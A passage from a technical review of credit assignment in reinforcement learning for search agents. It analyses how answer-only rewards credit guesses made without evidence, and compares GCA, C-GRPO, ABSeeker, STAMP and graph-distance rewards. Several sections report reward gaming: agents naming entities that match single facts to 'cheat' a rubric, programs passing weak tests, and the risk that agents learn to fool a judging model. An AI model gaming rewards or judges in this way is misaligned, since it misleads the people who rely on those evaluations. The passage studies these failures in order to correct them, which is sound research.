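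An agent that answered only from evidence would usually fail such a question in every rollout, and GRPO would then make no update. But Search-R1 answered 1,697 of the 3,321 correctly at least once. On 831 of these it was right in every rollout, which again produced no update. On the other 866, almost 10% of the training set, only some rollouts were right, so training reinforced whatever those rollouts had done. The three methods that also credit individual steps had the same problem, with 890 such questions for GiGPO, 859 for Tree-GRPO and 698 for IGPO.

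Zhao and colleagues, who later repaired the collection, say only that this training signal "may largely reflect" correct guesses from memory. They are right to be cautious, because Wikipedia often states a fact on several pages, so an agent can find evidence that the question writers didn't list. It can also find one of two necessary facts and remember the other.

The problem looks smaller when measured by rollouts. In Liu and colleagues' training logs on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, right answers without retrieved support made up 2–3% of all rollouts. The two figures are compatible because a question counts towards the 10% even if only one of its rollouts was right.

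### The grounding gap

GRPO compares each rollout with the others in its group, so the effect of a rewarded guess depends on how well the rest did. In October 2026, Liu and colleagues worked out how this comparison affects rollouts that find evidence, and used the result to motivate a correction to GRPO.

Take a group of $n$ rollouts of one question. A share $p_H$ of them retrieved text containing the answer. Of these, a fraction $a_1$ answered correctly, compared with a fraction $a_0$ of the rest. The difference, $\Delta = a_1 - a_0$, is the grounding gap. The group's mean reward is

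$$\mu = p_H a_1 + (1-p_H)\,a_0$$

Subtracting this from $a_1$ leaves $(1-p_H)\Delta$, which is how far the rollouts with evidence beat the group's average. There are $np_H$ of them, and GRPO divides by the standard deviation $\sigma$, so their total advantage is

$$\sum_{i:\,\text{evidence}} A_i = \frac{n\,p_H(1-p_H)\,\Delta}{\sigma}$$

The rollouts without evidence get the same total with the opposite sign, because the advantages in a group add up to zero.

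The table applies this to ten rollouts, five of which found the evidence.

| Right with evidence | Right without evidence | Standard deviation | Total advantage of the five with evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40% | 0.50 | +1.0 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.49 | 0 |
| 60% | 80% | 0.46 | −1.1 |

In the first row, a right answer gets +1 and a wrong one −1. Three of the five rollouts that find the evidence are right and two are wrong, so they total +1, an average of +0.2 each. In the second row, the average is zero, and in the third, training pushes the agent away from finding the evidence. The agent uses evidence equally well in all three rows, which differ only in how often the other rollouts succeed without it.

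The gap also shrinks when an agent misuses what it finds. It could even turn negative on a question like the one about the cue ball, where the agent had evidence and still answered "red", because a model that skipped the search would probably have said "white".

A gap of zero isn't necessarily a fault. If a model reliably knows the answer to a question, searching doesn't make its answer more accurate, so a reward for accuracy doesn't encourage it. The harm comes if the agent then searches less on questions it can't answer from memory. We can't tell from the identity whether this happens, because it adds up advantages within one group, while the update also depends on how each token's probability responds and on what the model carries over from one question to another.

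Even when the gap is positive, much of the credit goes to the wrong steps. Liu and colleagues sampled rollouts at four points in a Search-R1 training run and examined the searches up to the first one that returned the answer. Before training, 51% of the tokens in those searches belonged to rollouts that went on to answer wrongly, so an outcome reward would tend to penalise those tokens. That share fell to 38% by the last checkpoint. Meanwhile, among the tokens in rollouts that answered correctly, the share from unsupported rollouts or from searches made after the answer had appeared rose from 33% to 40%. At the last checkpoint, nearly three quarters of these tokens came from the later searches. Some of those searches may have been sensible checks, but others were presumably like the query about the location of McComb.

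### Supported answers before and after training

Liu and colleagues then measured whether training had changed how often evidence supported the right answers. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a model with 3 billion parameters, with the Search-R1 recipe and tested it on seven question sets. Questions in the first three sets in the table mostly need one fact each, and those in the other four need several.

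| Question set | Exact match, before → after | Retrieved the answer, before → after | Supported share of right answers, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 16.2% → 47.2% | 59.9% → 70.3% | 89.3% → 97.4% |
| TriviaQA | 25.8% → 62.7% | 60.2% → 73.6% | 86.1% → 95.5% |
| PopQA | 16.5% → 40.3% | 43.9% → 54.9% | 88.0% → 97.5% |
| HotpotQA | 12.4% → 36.4% | 42.3% → 46.9% | 76.8% → 79.3% |
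| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 10.7% → 34.9% | 33.6% → 33.8% | 46.7% → 55.1% |
| MuSiQue | 4.2% → 12.1% | 25.8% → 21.9% | 88.3% → 71.8% |
| Bamboogle | 12.0% → 28.0% | 35.2% → 19.2% | 84.0% → 42.9% |

Exact match rose on all seven sets after training, but on MuSiQue and Bamboogle the agent retrieved the answer less often and a smaller share of its right answers had support. Bamboogle has only 125 questions, so the counts are small. Right answers there rose from 25 to 35, but the number with support fell from 21 to 15, so unsupported right answers rose from 4 to 20.

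The pattern was different on MuSiQue, where supported right answers rose slightly, from 9.1% to 9.9% of all questions, while unsupported right answers rose from 1.2% to 3.9%. Most of the agent's improvement there came from unsupported answers.

Over all seven sets, the supported share changed little. Liu and colleagues report an average of 75.0% before training and 76.9% after, which they calculate by multiplying averages together. A plain average of the seven shares fell from 79.9% to 77.1%. With a larger 30-billion-parameter model, the share rose on every set, including from 86.2% to 93.2% on Bamboogle. These results come from a single Search-R1 run at each size, so they show that training on answers can reduce support on some questions, but not that it generally does.

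It is also unclear whether a shrinking grounding gap caused the two declines. On Bamboogle, the untrained agent was right 47.7% of the time when it had retrieved the answer and 4.9% when it hadn't. After training, the figures were 62.5% and 19.8%, so the difference stayed at about 43 points. The gap in the identity compares rollouts of the same question, while this difference pools different questions, and those with easy-to-find evidence may also be easier to answer. Still, it gives no sign that retrieving evidence had stopped helping the agent answer correctly. Liu and colleagues say only that the decline is consistent with their identity. The agent may instead have learned how much searching its training questions needed, then stopped too soon on harder ones.

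The agent's answers also improved less than the gains in exact match suggest. The supported shares use a more lenient score that accepts any answer containing the reference answer. Average lenient accuracy rose from about 32% to 39%, while exact match rose from 14% to 37%. So about two thirds of the gain in exact match came from giving answers in the expected form. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, exact match more than tripled, but lenient accuracy stayed at about 37%.

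These results rely on the string check described earlier. When Liu and colleagues ran it on the documents that HotpotQA lists as evidence, it missed the answer in 3.6% of questions, but in only 34 of 84,966 when they excluded yes-or-no questions. That test doesn't measure accidental matches, which become more common as an agent retrieves more text, so part of a fall in measured support could reflect fewer searches. The check also covers only the final answer, so a multi-hop rollout passes even if the agent guessed the first fact.

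Zhao and colleagues also measured recall, the share of the supporting evidence that an agent's searches returned, which doesn't depend on matching words. They ran agents built on Qwen3-8B on 2,000 questions with listed supporting documents. Search-R1, which was trained only on answers, again found somewhat less of the evidence, with a recall of 37.2% compared with 41.7% for its untrained counterpart. However, the lower recall could mean that it stopped searching once it had enough evidence.

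### When answer rewards favour good reasoning

Rewarding answers can also improve the route without anyone checking it. Wen, Liu and colleagues make this claim in the title of their 2026 ICLR paper, *Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards implicitly incentivizes correct reasoning in base LLMs*. The intuition is that good reasoning leads to more right answers, so rewarding right answers also rewards good reasoning.

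The algebra of the grounding gap supports the claim if rollouts with sound reasoning succeed more often than the others. Let $\Delta$ be the success rate of the sound rollouts minus that of the others. The total advantage of sound reasoning has the same sign as $\Delta$, so an argument that GRPO favours good routes has to assume that $\Delta$ is positive.

Lu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *ContextRL*, report figures that help test this assumption. They trained a model to answer questions about images, including mathematics problems with diagrams. A second model judged each response against a full worked solution, not just the final answer. In one example, the model gave the correct count of four horses in a photograph, even though it had missed one clearly visible horse and invented another behind a fence.

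One pass through the training questions produced about 230,000 responses, of which the judge rejected 118,000. Lu and colleagues identified 20,600 of the rejected responses as right answers with faulty reasoning, counting only those that also failed a check by a larger model. When people inspected 1,000 such cases, they found real errors in 95.8%. The 20,600 responses are 8.9% of all responses, and roughly 15% of those with right answers if almost every response the judge accepted had the right answer.

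These figures mostly support the claim in Wen and colleagues' title. If the judge's rejections were accurate, about one in six responses with faulty reasoning still reached the right answer. Sound reasoning nearly always does, so the gap between the two rates is large and positive. But an answer reward makes faulty reasoning less common only because it usually leads to a wrong answer. When faulty reasoning reaches the right answer, it gets as much credit as sound reasoning.

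Training on right answers reached by faulty reasoning did a little harm. Lu and colleagues trained the model to imitate sets of 50,000 solutions with right answers, in which between 0% and 30% had faulty reasoning. Raising that share from 0% to 30% lowered scores on two tests of mathematics with images, from 78.6% to 77.0% on MathVista and from 63.1% to 61.3% on We-Math. The score barely changed on HRBench8K, which tests perception of high-resolution images. Imitation doesn't penalize failed attempts, so these results don't reproduce reinforcement learning. In a reinforcement learning comparison, the average score over eight tests was 66.7% when the judge was given the worked solution and 64.7% when it was given only the final answer.

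The condition holds less reliably for search agents, because they can answer some questions from memory. On an obscure question, a model might be right 2% of the time from memory and 60% of the time from evidence it finds, so rewarding correct answers strongly favours searching. On a question about a famous singer, it might be right 80% of the time from memory, and the same reward then favours skipping the search. A model that reasons badly about a diagram seldom has such a reliable alternative source for the answer. Whether answer rewards teach good searching therefore depends on how many training questions the model can already answer without searching.

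### New abilities or better odds

Training on answers might also change which questions an agent can solve at all. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, April 2026) examined this with PASS@(k,T), the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds when each is limited to $T$ rounds of tool use, which here are searches. If training only makes an agent more consistent, the untrained agent should catch up when both get many attempts, as Yue and colleagues had reported for mathematics.

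Zhai and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 200 HotpotQA questions, using GRPO and a reward of 1 for an exact match. For comparison, they trained another copy to imitate worked examples for the same 200 questions. Each question had its own library of ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and each search returned one.

The test used 100 bridge questions, where the agent needs one fact to search for the next, and 100 comparison questions, where it can look up two facts separately. Each agent made 64 attempts per question at each search limit.

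| Test | Untrained | Trained on answers | Trained on worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge, one attempt, up to 5 searches | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| Bridge, 64 attempts, up to 5 searches | 77% | 81% | 73% |
| Bridge, 64 attempts, 1 search | 67% | 71% | 54% |
| Comparison, one attempt, up to 5 searches | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| Comparison, 64 attempts, no search | 6% | 24% | 67% |

On bridge questions, training on final answers slightly lowered the success rate of a single attempt but raised the number of questions the agent solved at least once in 64 attempts, with five gained and one lost. Zhai and colleagues conclude that training extended what the agent can do, which is the opposite of the pattern in mathematics.

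The evidence for that is thin. If each of the six changed questions had been equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur 22% of the time. Failing 64 times also doesn't prove that the untrained agent can't answer a question, because an agent that succeeds in 1% of attempts would fail 64 times in a row about half the time. The paper's own explanation is that training makes some of the model's existing strategies more common, which fits a rise from very rare to occasional success better than it fits a new ability.

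Counting a question as solved if any of 64 attempts succeeds also counts many lucky successes. Zhai and colleagues introduce bridge questions as ones that a single search can't answer, yet the untrained agent solved 67 of the 100 with one search. It must have remembered or guessed part of the route, or found enough in a single paragraph. The five new successes seem less likely to be luck. On those questions, the untrained agent found the linking fact but failed to turn it into a useful second query. The trained agent copied the name from the first result and searched for it.

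So on bridge questions, training on answers seems to have improved how the agent used its first result. It didn't narrow the agent's searches. Over 64 attempts, the untrained agent produced an average of 40 different sequences of queries per question, and the one trained on answers produced 46. The agent trained on worked examples produced only 15.

Training also made the agent better at answering comparison questions without searching. The rise, from 6% to 24%, is less alarming than it looks, because training may mainly have made the agent more willing to answer. The untrained agent was right in only 1.5% of single attempts without a search, far below the rate for picking one of two candidates at random, so it probably gave no usable answer most of the time. Greater willingness to answer would also explain much of the agent's progress on comparison questions with search. When the limit was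 one search, the two agents did about equally well on a single attempt, at 27.7% and 28.9%. When the limit was five, the untrained agent fell to 18.6% while the trained one stayed at 27.8%. Being more willing to answer helps an agent that would otherwise search until its budget runs out, but it could also lead an agent to answer before it has the evidence.

### Rewarding programs that only pass weak tests

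If training rewards some undeserved successes, the model might learn to produce more of them. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, July 2026) tested this for computer programs in a preregistered experiment, meaning that Zhang fixed the main comparisons before collecting the data.

Programming tasks often come with so few tests that a wrong program can pass. Zhang used 250 tasks from MBPP, which has about three tests per task. Zhang rewarded one group of models for passing these tests and another for passing a separate set of about 105 per task. All the models started from the same 1.5-billion-parameter model and trained for 400 steps, with five repetitions per group. Zhang then scored both groups on new tasks, using the larger set of tests.

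The models trained on stricter tests finished 0.20 percentage points ahead, with a 90% interval from −0.42 to +0.74. Any average benefit from the stricter tests was small, well within the 1.5-point margin Zhang had set in advance, even though the weak tests did make mistakes. They rewarded 2,821 programs that failed the stricter tests, and a later audit confirmed that about 48% of these, after weighting, were wrong. Many of the others failed because of flaws in the stricter tests.

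The share of wrongly rewarded programs was at its long-run level from the first steps. In two more model families, the share stayed flat in one and declined in the other. The models produced the same wrong outputs before training. Zhang therefore suggests that the weak tests rewarded errors the models were already making and did not teach them to exploit the tests, though this part of the analysis was exploratory. The reward treated correct and wrongly rewarded programs alike and so favoured neither, as happens with answers from memory and answers from evidence.

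This is better evidence about repeated undeserved rewards than experiments with random grading errors, because the tests accept the same wrong program every time. An answer from memory is likewise rewarded whenever the same question comes up. But a habit of answering without searching can carry over to every question the agent sees, unlike a program that passes three weak tests on one task, which is of little use on another. That habit would work on famous facts and fail on obscure ones, so its effect on average accuracy could be small even as the agent found less evidence. Zhang's models were also small and trained briefly, and the experiment doesn't show whether larger models or longer training would give the same result.

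## How can credit follow the evidence an agent found?

A trainer who already knows some of the evidence behind an answer can check whether a rollout found it and adjust the credit to match. Every training question comes with at least a reference answer. Some methods also use a prepared list of facts or clues for each question. Others use a graph that links the entities in the question, such as people, places and organisations, to the answer. The table lists five methods, starting with the one that needs the least preparation.

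| Method | Prepared besides the reference answer | What it checks | Where the credit goes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounded Credit Assignment | Nothing | Whether retrieved text contains the answer | Searches and final answer, separately |
| C-GRPO | The facts stated in the question | Whether the final response names, cites and connects them | The whole rollout |
| ABSeeker | Clues traced back from the answer | Whether a step finds or rejects a clue | Each step |
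| STAMP | A graph of entities and relations | Whether cited pages support them | The action that first turned up each page |
| Graph-distance reward | A graph with the answer marked | How close the retrieved entities are to the answer | Each step |

### Looking for the answer in the search results

Liu and colleagues showed that GRPO favours finding evidence only to the extent that it makes answers more accurate, and they proposed Grounded Credit Assignment (GCA) as a correction. GCA keeps the outcome reward and GRPO's comparison between rollouts, then raises or lowers the advantage of individual tokens by up to 10%.

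The method sorts the agent's tokens into searches up to the first one that returned the answer, all other searches, and the final answer. The table gives the largest change to a token's advantage in each case, as a share of the advantage's size. A plus sign means more reward or a smaller penalty.

| Rollout | Searches up to the first hit | Other searches | Final answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved the answer, answered correctly | +5% | −1% | +10% |
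| Retrieved the answer, answered wrongly | +5% | −2% | −10% |
| Retrieved the answer, ran out of turns | +5% | −1% | No change |
| Didn't retrieve it, answered wrongly | None | No change | No change |
| Didn't retrieve it, answered correctly, library contains it | None | −2% | −1% |
| Didn't retrieve it, answered correctly, library lacks it | None | Excluded | Excluded |

If the cue ball rollout, which found the evidence but answered wrongly, had an advantage of −0.82, GCA could reduce the penalty on the search to −0.78 and increase the penalty on the answer to −0.90. The trainer checks whether the library contains an answer by searching with queries built from the reference answer. It counts the answer as available if any rollout in the group retrieved it.

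The size of a token's correction, up to the maximum, depends on how confident the model was when it chose that token. Positive corrections are larger for uncertain choices, such as an unusual query word that helped. Confident choices receive most of the negative correction, for example when the model assigned a high probability to a wrong year.

Since no correction exceeds 10%, GCA can't turn a reward into a penalty or a penalty into a reward. When Liu and colleagues tried stronger corrections, by removing the limit on individual tokens and penalising wrong answers more heavily, the model's word choices became far more random within 145 steps, and then training collapsed. The penalty also applied to words and formatting that the agent needs in its good rollouts.

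Even a small correction can matter because it doesn't cancel out. In the earlier group of ten rollouts, the five with evidence had a total advantage of zero because both halves of the group were right 60% of the time. GCA raises the advantage of the searches in all five by up to 5% of its magnitude, so their total can reach +0.24.

With the 3-billion-parameter model, average exact match rose by 5.7 points, from 37.4% to 43.1%, and the share of right answers that were supported rose from 76.9% to 93.4%. A plain average of that share over the seven question sets rose similarly, from 77.1% to 95.1%. On Bamboogle, where training on answers alone had cut the share to 42.9%, GCA's agent reached 96.0%. The 30-billion-parameter model gained 6.3 points of exact match, but its supported share was already 92.3% and rose only to 94.1%.

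Nearly all the improvement on the smaller model came from finding evidence more often. The agent retrieved the answer on 64.7% of questions, up from 45.8%, but when it did, it was right about 66% of the time with either method. By the lenient score, unsupported right answers fell from about 9% of all questions to 3%. The penalty on such answers is at most 1%, so they probably fell more because the agent searched better than because it was discouraged from guessing.

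The supported share is a flawed measure of success because GCA trains the agent on the same string check used to calculate it. An agent could raise the share by retrieving more text that happens to contain the answer. The gain in exact match is therefore better evidence that the additional searches were useful.

The split at the first hit is also crude. In the castle rollout, the agent ran two fruitless queries about the singer's birthplace before it reached the passage about Casa Loma. Liu and colleagues label those two queries redundant, but their formula gives the positive correction to every valid search before the first hit. The split still seems to help, since exact match fell to 40.3% and the supported share to 82.0% when they merged all searches into one group.

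The size of GCA's gain is uncertain. Each correction is a coefficient multiplied by an overall strength setting, so halving every coefficient should have the same effect as halving the strength. But on the smaller model, halving the coefficients gave 41.2% and halving the strength gave 43.7%. On the larger model, corrections at 50%, 75% and 100% of their normal size gave 51.9%, 48.0% and 52.6%. The dip at 75% has no obvious cause, so results may vary by several points from run to run, although three repetitions of the standard setting differed much less. Some improvement is still likely, because every setting but one beat Search-R1 on the smaller model and all of them did on the larger one.

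### Checking each fact in the question

GCA counts a rollout as supported once the answer appears in the search results, even if the agent ignored most of the question. *Chaining the Evidence* (Zhang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. The question starts with a charity that raises money for three health organisations, leads through a hospital, a city, a bus depot and a highway to a scenic road, and asks who took over the road in the early 1970s.

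An agent trained on answers alone worked from the last few clues, found a page on Ontario's Thousand Islands Parkway, and correctly answered "St. Lawrence Parks Commission". It never identified the city, Kingston, and suggested Ottawa or St. Paul in its reasoning. GCA would treat this as a fully supported success because the page names the commission.

Their method, C-GRPO, gives such an answer less credit than one that accounts for the whole question. Before training, a language model splits each question into single facts, with placeholders for the names the agent has to find. After each rollout, a judging model applies three checks to every fact:

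1. The final response must name everything the fact refers to.
2. The pages cited in the response must support the fact with those names filled in.
3. Other supported facts must link it to the final answer, unless it mentions the answer itself.

The rubric score is the share of facts that pass all three checks. A right answer gets a reward of 0.7, plus up to 0.3 depending on how its rubric score compares with the best in the group. A wrong answer gets 0. As in plain GRPO, every step of a rollout then gets the same advantage.

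Under C-GRPO, the agent can search in any order, and it can give names other than those the question writers had in mind if the cited pages support them. But it is still expected to establish every clue. The parkway agent could arguably identify the road from the last few clues, and some people would call its route efficient. On a harder question, an agent that relies on the last few clues can settle on a road that fits them but contradicts the first.

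Zhang and colleagues trained models with 4 and 30 billion parameters, starting from versions that had already learned to imitate good searches. The table shows BrowseComp scores for the larger model. Training used a context limit of 64,000 tokens, and the second column shows scores with twice that limit.

| Training | 64,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 12.2% | 20.5% |
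| Then GRPO on final answers | 16.0% | 18.9% |
| Then C-GRPO | 17.9% | 24.8% |

Training on answers helped at the limit used in training but hurt slightly at a higher limit. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts. The GRPO agent's tool calls rose slightly midway through training and then kept falling, while the C-GRPO agent's fell at first and then rose. On BrowseComp questions that all the agents had solved, the GRPO agent fully documented 4.0 of about 10 facts on average, down from 4.5 before reinforcement learning. The C-GRPO agent fully documented 5.2, so about half the facts were still not fully documented even when its answers were right.

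Without the check on links between facts, the agent learned to cheat by naming things that matched a single fact but had nothing to do with its answer. This is easy when a fact only calls for, say, a city known for its stone buildings. Removing the check lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's BrowseComp score from 17.5% to 15.1%. Giving rubric rewards to wrong answers as well as right ones lowered the score to 13.3%, because a well-documented wrong answer could then get a positive advantage.

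People checked the judging model on ten rollouts. They agreed with 97.7% of its 128 decisions about names and 95.1% of its 164 decisions about support. If errors in the support decisions are independent, a question with ten facts has about a 40% chance of at least one such error, though each error changes only part of the score. The audit used rollouts from before reinforcement learning, so it doesn't test whether agents later learned to write responses that fool the judge.

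### The Earth's orbit under both methods

The rollout about the direction of the Earth's orbit shows how differently GCA and C-GRPO treat an unsupported right answer. Suppose this rollout belongs to one of three invented groups of five, and C-GRPO has only one fact to check, the direction itself. The table shows its advantage.

| The other four rollouts | GRPO | GCA | C-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| One right with support, three wrong | +1.22 | +1.20 for the search, +1.21 for the answer | +0.84 |
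| One right without support, three wrong | +1.22 | As above, or excluded if the library lacks the evidence | +1.22 |
| All right, one with support | 0 | 0 | −0.50 |

The GCA figures assume the largest possible correction. In the first group, the unsupported rollout loses at most 2% of its advantage under GCA and about 31% under C-GRPO. The supported rollout's advantage starts at +1.22. GCA raises it to at most +1.29 for the search and +1.35 for the answer, while C-GRPO raises it to +1.55 throughout.

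In the second group, no rollout found evidence. Both right answers receive a reward of 0.7 under C-GRPO, but GRPO's rescaling restores their advantage to the full +1.22. C-GRPO therefore reduces the credit for an unsupported answer only when another rollout in the group documented more evidence. If the library lacks the evidence, GCA does better because it removes the unsupported rollout from the update.

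In the third group, every advantage under GRPO is zero, so GCA has nothing to adjust. This is likely to happen with questions the model answers reliably without searching, so GCA can't train the agent to look up those answers. C-GRPO can, because it gives the supported rollout an advantage of +2 and the others −0.50.

### Working back from the answer

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) scores every step of a rollout. A language model first receives the question and its answer, then searches the web for the clues that connect them. For a question whose answer is the skincare brand CeraVe, it found six clues, including the brand's use of ceramides, its purchase by L'Oréal, and the 1904 graduation of L'Oréal's founder, Eugène Schueller.

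A language model then compares each step with the clues. Each step starts with a score of 1, so reasonable exploration is not penalized in itself, and the final score must lie between 0 and 2.

| What the step does | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Finds or verifies a correct clue | +0.8 |
| Rules out a wrong candidate | +0.4 |
| Wrongly dismisses a correct clue | −0.8 |
| Submits the right answer | +1.0 |
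| Submits a wrong answer | −1.0 |

In one rollout on the CeraVe question, the agent connected ceramides to the brand at step 22 and scored 1.8. At step 35, it confirmed two clues, the L'Oréal purchase and Schueller's graduation, and scored the maximum of 2. At step 56, it abandoned CeraVe for a wrong candidate it had considered earlier and scored 0.2. It submitted a wrong answer at step 64 and scored 0.

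Training compares the scores with those from other rollouts of the same question. Each step's advantage also includes the scores of later steps, discounted by how far away they are, so a query gets some credit for what it leads to. Lu and colleagues also use the scores in an earlier imitation stage, where the model learns more from high-scoring steps.

ABSeeker does little to discourage lucky guesses. A guessing agent's earlier steps would score less than those of a rollout that followed the evidence, but submitting the right answer scores 2, the maximum, whether or not the agent found any clues.

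The list of clues can also disadvantage a valid alternative route. Lu, Ye and colleagues assume that a question's constraints and its answer define a single valid path of evidence. A different page that states the same fact should still count, but a step that makes progress through a fact missing from the list scores only 1, the same as a harmless step that makes no progress. If the other rollouts found listed clues, that step scores below average and loses credit. A mistaken clue would do more harm, because the agent could lose 0.8 for correctly rejecting it.

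The first stage used 8,500 rollouts and the second used 1,000 questions. The resulting 4-billion-parameter agent scored 37.3% on BrowseComp, and 55.3% when it could also manage its context during long searches. These scores are high for a small model, but comparing them with those of agents trained on other data doesn't isolate the effect of the step scores.

### Partial credit for a near miss

Developers often generate hard training questions from a graph of known facts, so they have the names of all the entities the agent should find along the way. E-GRPO uses these names to give failed rollouts partial credit. An agent that identifies three of four hidden people but gives the wrong answer gets more credit than one that identifies nobody.

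Zhang and colleagues compared E-GRPO with their own method, and its results against plain GRPO were mixed. With a 64,000-token context, the 30-billion-parameter model scored 13.1% on BrowseComp with E-GRPO and 16.0% with plain GRPO, but on the general assistant benchmark GAIA it scored 52.8% with E-GRPO and 51.1% with plain GRPO. They warn that rewarding failed rollouts may mislead training, as it did when they gave rubric rewards to wrong answers. The partial reward applies to the entire rollout, so it also rewards the wrong answer. ABSeeker avoids this by giving useful steps a high score and the wrong answer a low one.

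### Tracing a page to the search that found it

*STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses a graph of the same kind to credit individual actions. Each training question comes with its hidden entities and the relations between them. After a rollout, a judging model checks which of these entities and relations are supported by the pages the agent cited. The trainer then traces each supporting page back to the action that first found it.

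If a query brings up a page at turn 5 and the agent doesn't open it until turn 20, Xu and colleagues credit the query, because they regard writing a good query as the hardest part of a long search. Crediting every step that encountered the page lowered the BrowseComp score from 20.9% to 19.2%.

Each supported entity or relation adds 0.03 of credit, divided equally among the pages that support it, and no step can receive more than 0.10. Suppose one query finds the only two pages that support a hidden entity and one of its relations, so it receives 0.06. If the rollout's advantage is +1.22, the query's advantage rises by 6% to +1.30. If the rollout failed and its advantage is −0.82, the penalty on the query shrinks by 6% to −0.77. The other steps keep the rollout's original advantage.

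Xu and colleagues also found that rollouts whose citations supported none of the expected evidence were right 18.0% of the time, compared with 30.8% when they supported only entities and 69.1% when they supported a relation. Some of the correct answers in the first group may have come from good evidence that was uncited or missing from the graph, but others were presumably guesses or answers from memory. STAMP doesn't reduce the reward for any of them, because its correction can only increase a positive advantage or shrink a negative one.

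STAMP discourages alternative routes less than a method that penalises steps outside the graph. A step that finds valid evidence by another route gets no bonus, but it keeps its share of the credit for a right answer.

The main experiment added STAMP to three rewards and used a 30-billion-parameter model. BrowseComp-ZH is a Chinese counterpart of BrowseComp, and xbench-DS is another test of long searches.

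| Reward | BrowseComp, without → with STAMP | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answer only | 18.9% → 20.9% | 30.8% → 36.3% | 70% → 73% |
| C-GRPO | 18.3% → 20.5% | 31.1% → 34.6% | 69% → 71% |
| E-GRPO | 15.9% → 17.0% | 27.7% → 29.4% | 65% → 65% |

STAMP raised eight of the nine scores and left the other unchanged, which is reasonable evidence that it helps, but the gains are sensitive to its settings. With the final-answer reward, per-step limits of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 gave BrowseComp scores of 17.9%, 20.9% and 16.3%. Reducing the credit for each entity or relation from 0.03 to 0.01 gave 17.8%. A weaker correction should move the score toward plain GRPO's 18.9%, not below it, so a point or more of these differences may be chance.

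Replacing the judging model with a check for matching names and keywords lowered the BrowseComp score to 15.6%, well below the score without STAMP. L'Oréal and CeraVe can both appear on a page with no statement that one bought the other, so matching words is a poor test of a relation. String matching may work for GCA because it checks only for the final answer and makes small corrections. The comparison is imperfect because STAMP's judge is also limited to cited pages.

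In an audit of 200 rollouts, the judge agreed with people on 96.0% of decisions about entities and 97.3% of those about relations. Most disagreements involved evidence that a page implied but didn't state. This audit was much larger than the one for C-GRPO but, like that one, it used rollouts from before reinforcement learning. STAMP gives an agent a reason to cite pages that the judge will accept, so an audit at the end of training would be more informative.

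### Measuring distance from the answer

A graph also allows a trainer to score progress without a judge for every relation. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Trajectory Rewards*, give each entity the score

$$c(v) = 2^{-d(v)}$$

where $d(v)$ is the number of links on the shortest path from entity $v$ to the answer. They use the example of a question that asks in which city the director of *Inception* was born. Christopher Nolan is one link from the answer, London, so he is worth 0.5, while London is worth 1. The genre "science fiction" is farther away and worth less.

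An entity earns its score when it first appears in the search results and again when the agent first uses it in its reasoning. If a search returns Nolan's name, that step earns 0.5. If the agent then mentions Nolan and searches for his birthplace, and the results mention London, the second step earns 1.5. Counting both events is meant to reward the agent for using what it retrieves.

The trainer then compares each step's score with the average for its rollout. Steps above the average gain credit and steps below it lose credit, in proportion to the size of the rollout's outcome advantage. A rollout that answers from memory and retrieves nothing on the graph scores zero at every step, so it keeps its full reward. However, a step that finds valid evidence outside the graph also scores zero, so it loses credit if other steps in the same rollout score above zero.

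Liu, Feng and colleagues tested whether distance measures progress by recording the closest each rollout had come to the answer so far. By the fourth step, rollouts that answered correctly had come within 0.54 links on average, compared with 2.56 for those that answered wrongly. By the eighth step, the figures were 0.12 and 3.42.

Those figures probably exaggerate how well distance predicts success. The closest distance reached so far can't increase within a rollout, yet its average across wrong rollouts rose from 2.45 links at the second step to 4.19 at the seventh, probably because shorter rollouts had ended and left a less successful set. A right rollout that retrieves the answer also reaches a distance of zero by definition. The correlation between a step's score and a correct final answer was 0.33, so the score accounts for only about 11% of the variation in correctness.

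The reward nevertheless improved on GRPO at both 8 and 30 billion parameters. At 8 billion, it also beat ARPO on all four benchmarks with the same number of rollouts. ARPO estimates the value of a step by trying several continuations from selected points, which made training take more compute. Removing the score for either retrieving entities or using them reduced performance.

Lu, Ye and colleagues object that rewards based on entities don't show whether a search or an inference was valid. In the *Inception* example, a page about the film's London premiere would put the agent at a distance of zero from the answer, so the search would earn the full score for reaching it, even though the page doesn't say where Nolan was born.

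## How can credit follow the difference each step made?

A trainer can also judge a step without a list of facts or a graph, by asking whether the agent would have reached the right answer without it. The step-level advantage is one measure of the difference a step made. Estimating it requires only a way to grade final answers, though most methods need extra computation to do so.

### Would the agent have got there anyway?

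Meulemans, Schug and colleagues (2023), in *Would I have gotten that reward?*, define an action's contribution to an outcome as

$$w = \frac{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{state}, \text{action})}{P(\text{outcome} \mid \text{state})} - 1$$

The denominator is the chance of the outcome averaged over all the actions the agent might take from that state, including the action being credited. The coefficient is positive if that action makes the outcome more likely than this average, and zero if it makes no difference.

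Suppose searching for a singer's birthplace gives the agent a 90% chance of a right answer. How much credit the search deserves depends on the agent's average chance of a right answer from the point just before it.

| Singer | Chance after the search | Average chance | Coefficient | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous | 90% | 85% | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Obscure | 90% | 10% | 8 | 0.80 |

The advantage is the difference between the two chances. The coefficient applies only when the agent reaches the outcome, so multiplying it by the average chance gives the advantage.

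In this formal sense, having many routes reduces the credit due to any one step. If the agent chooses among ten wordings of a query and all ten work equally well, each has a coefficient of zero, even though the agent needs one of them. An entropy bonus, by contrast, gives more weight to an answer that has many routes.

The credit for a step also shrinks as the agent takes it more often. Say the agent first searches for the obscure singer's birthplace in 10% of rollouts. Once it does so in 90%, its average chance of success is about 81%, and the coefficient has fallen from 8 to 0.11. The coefficient falls even though the search is as useful as before, because the agent has little left to learn about it.

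The same coefficient has a second form, which looks back from the outcome:

$$w = \frac{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state}, \text{outcome})}{P(\text{action} \mid \text{state})} - 1$$

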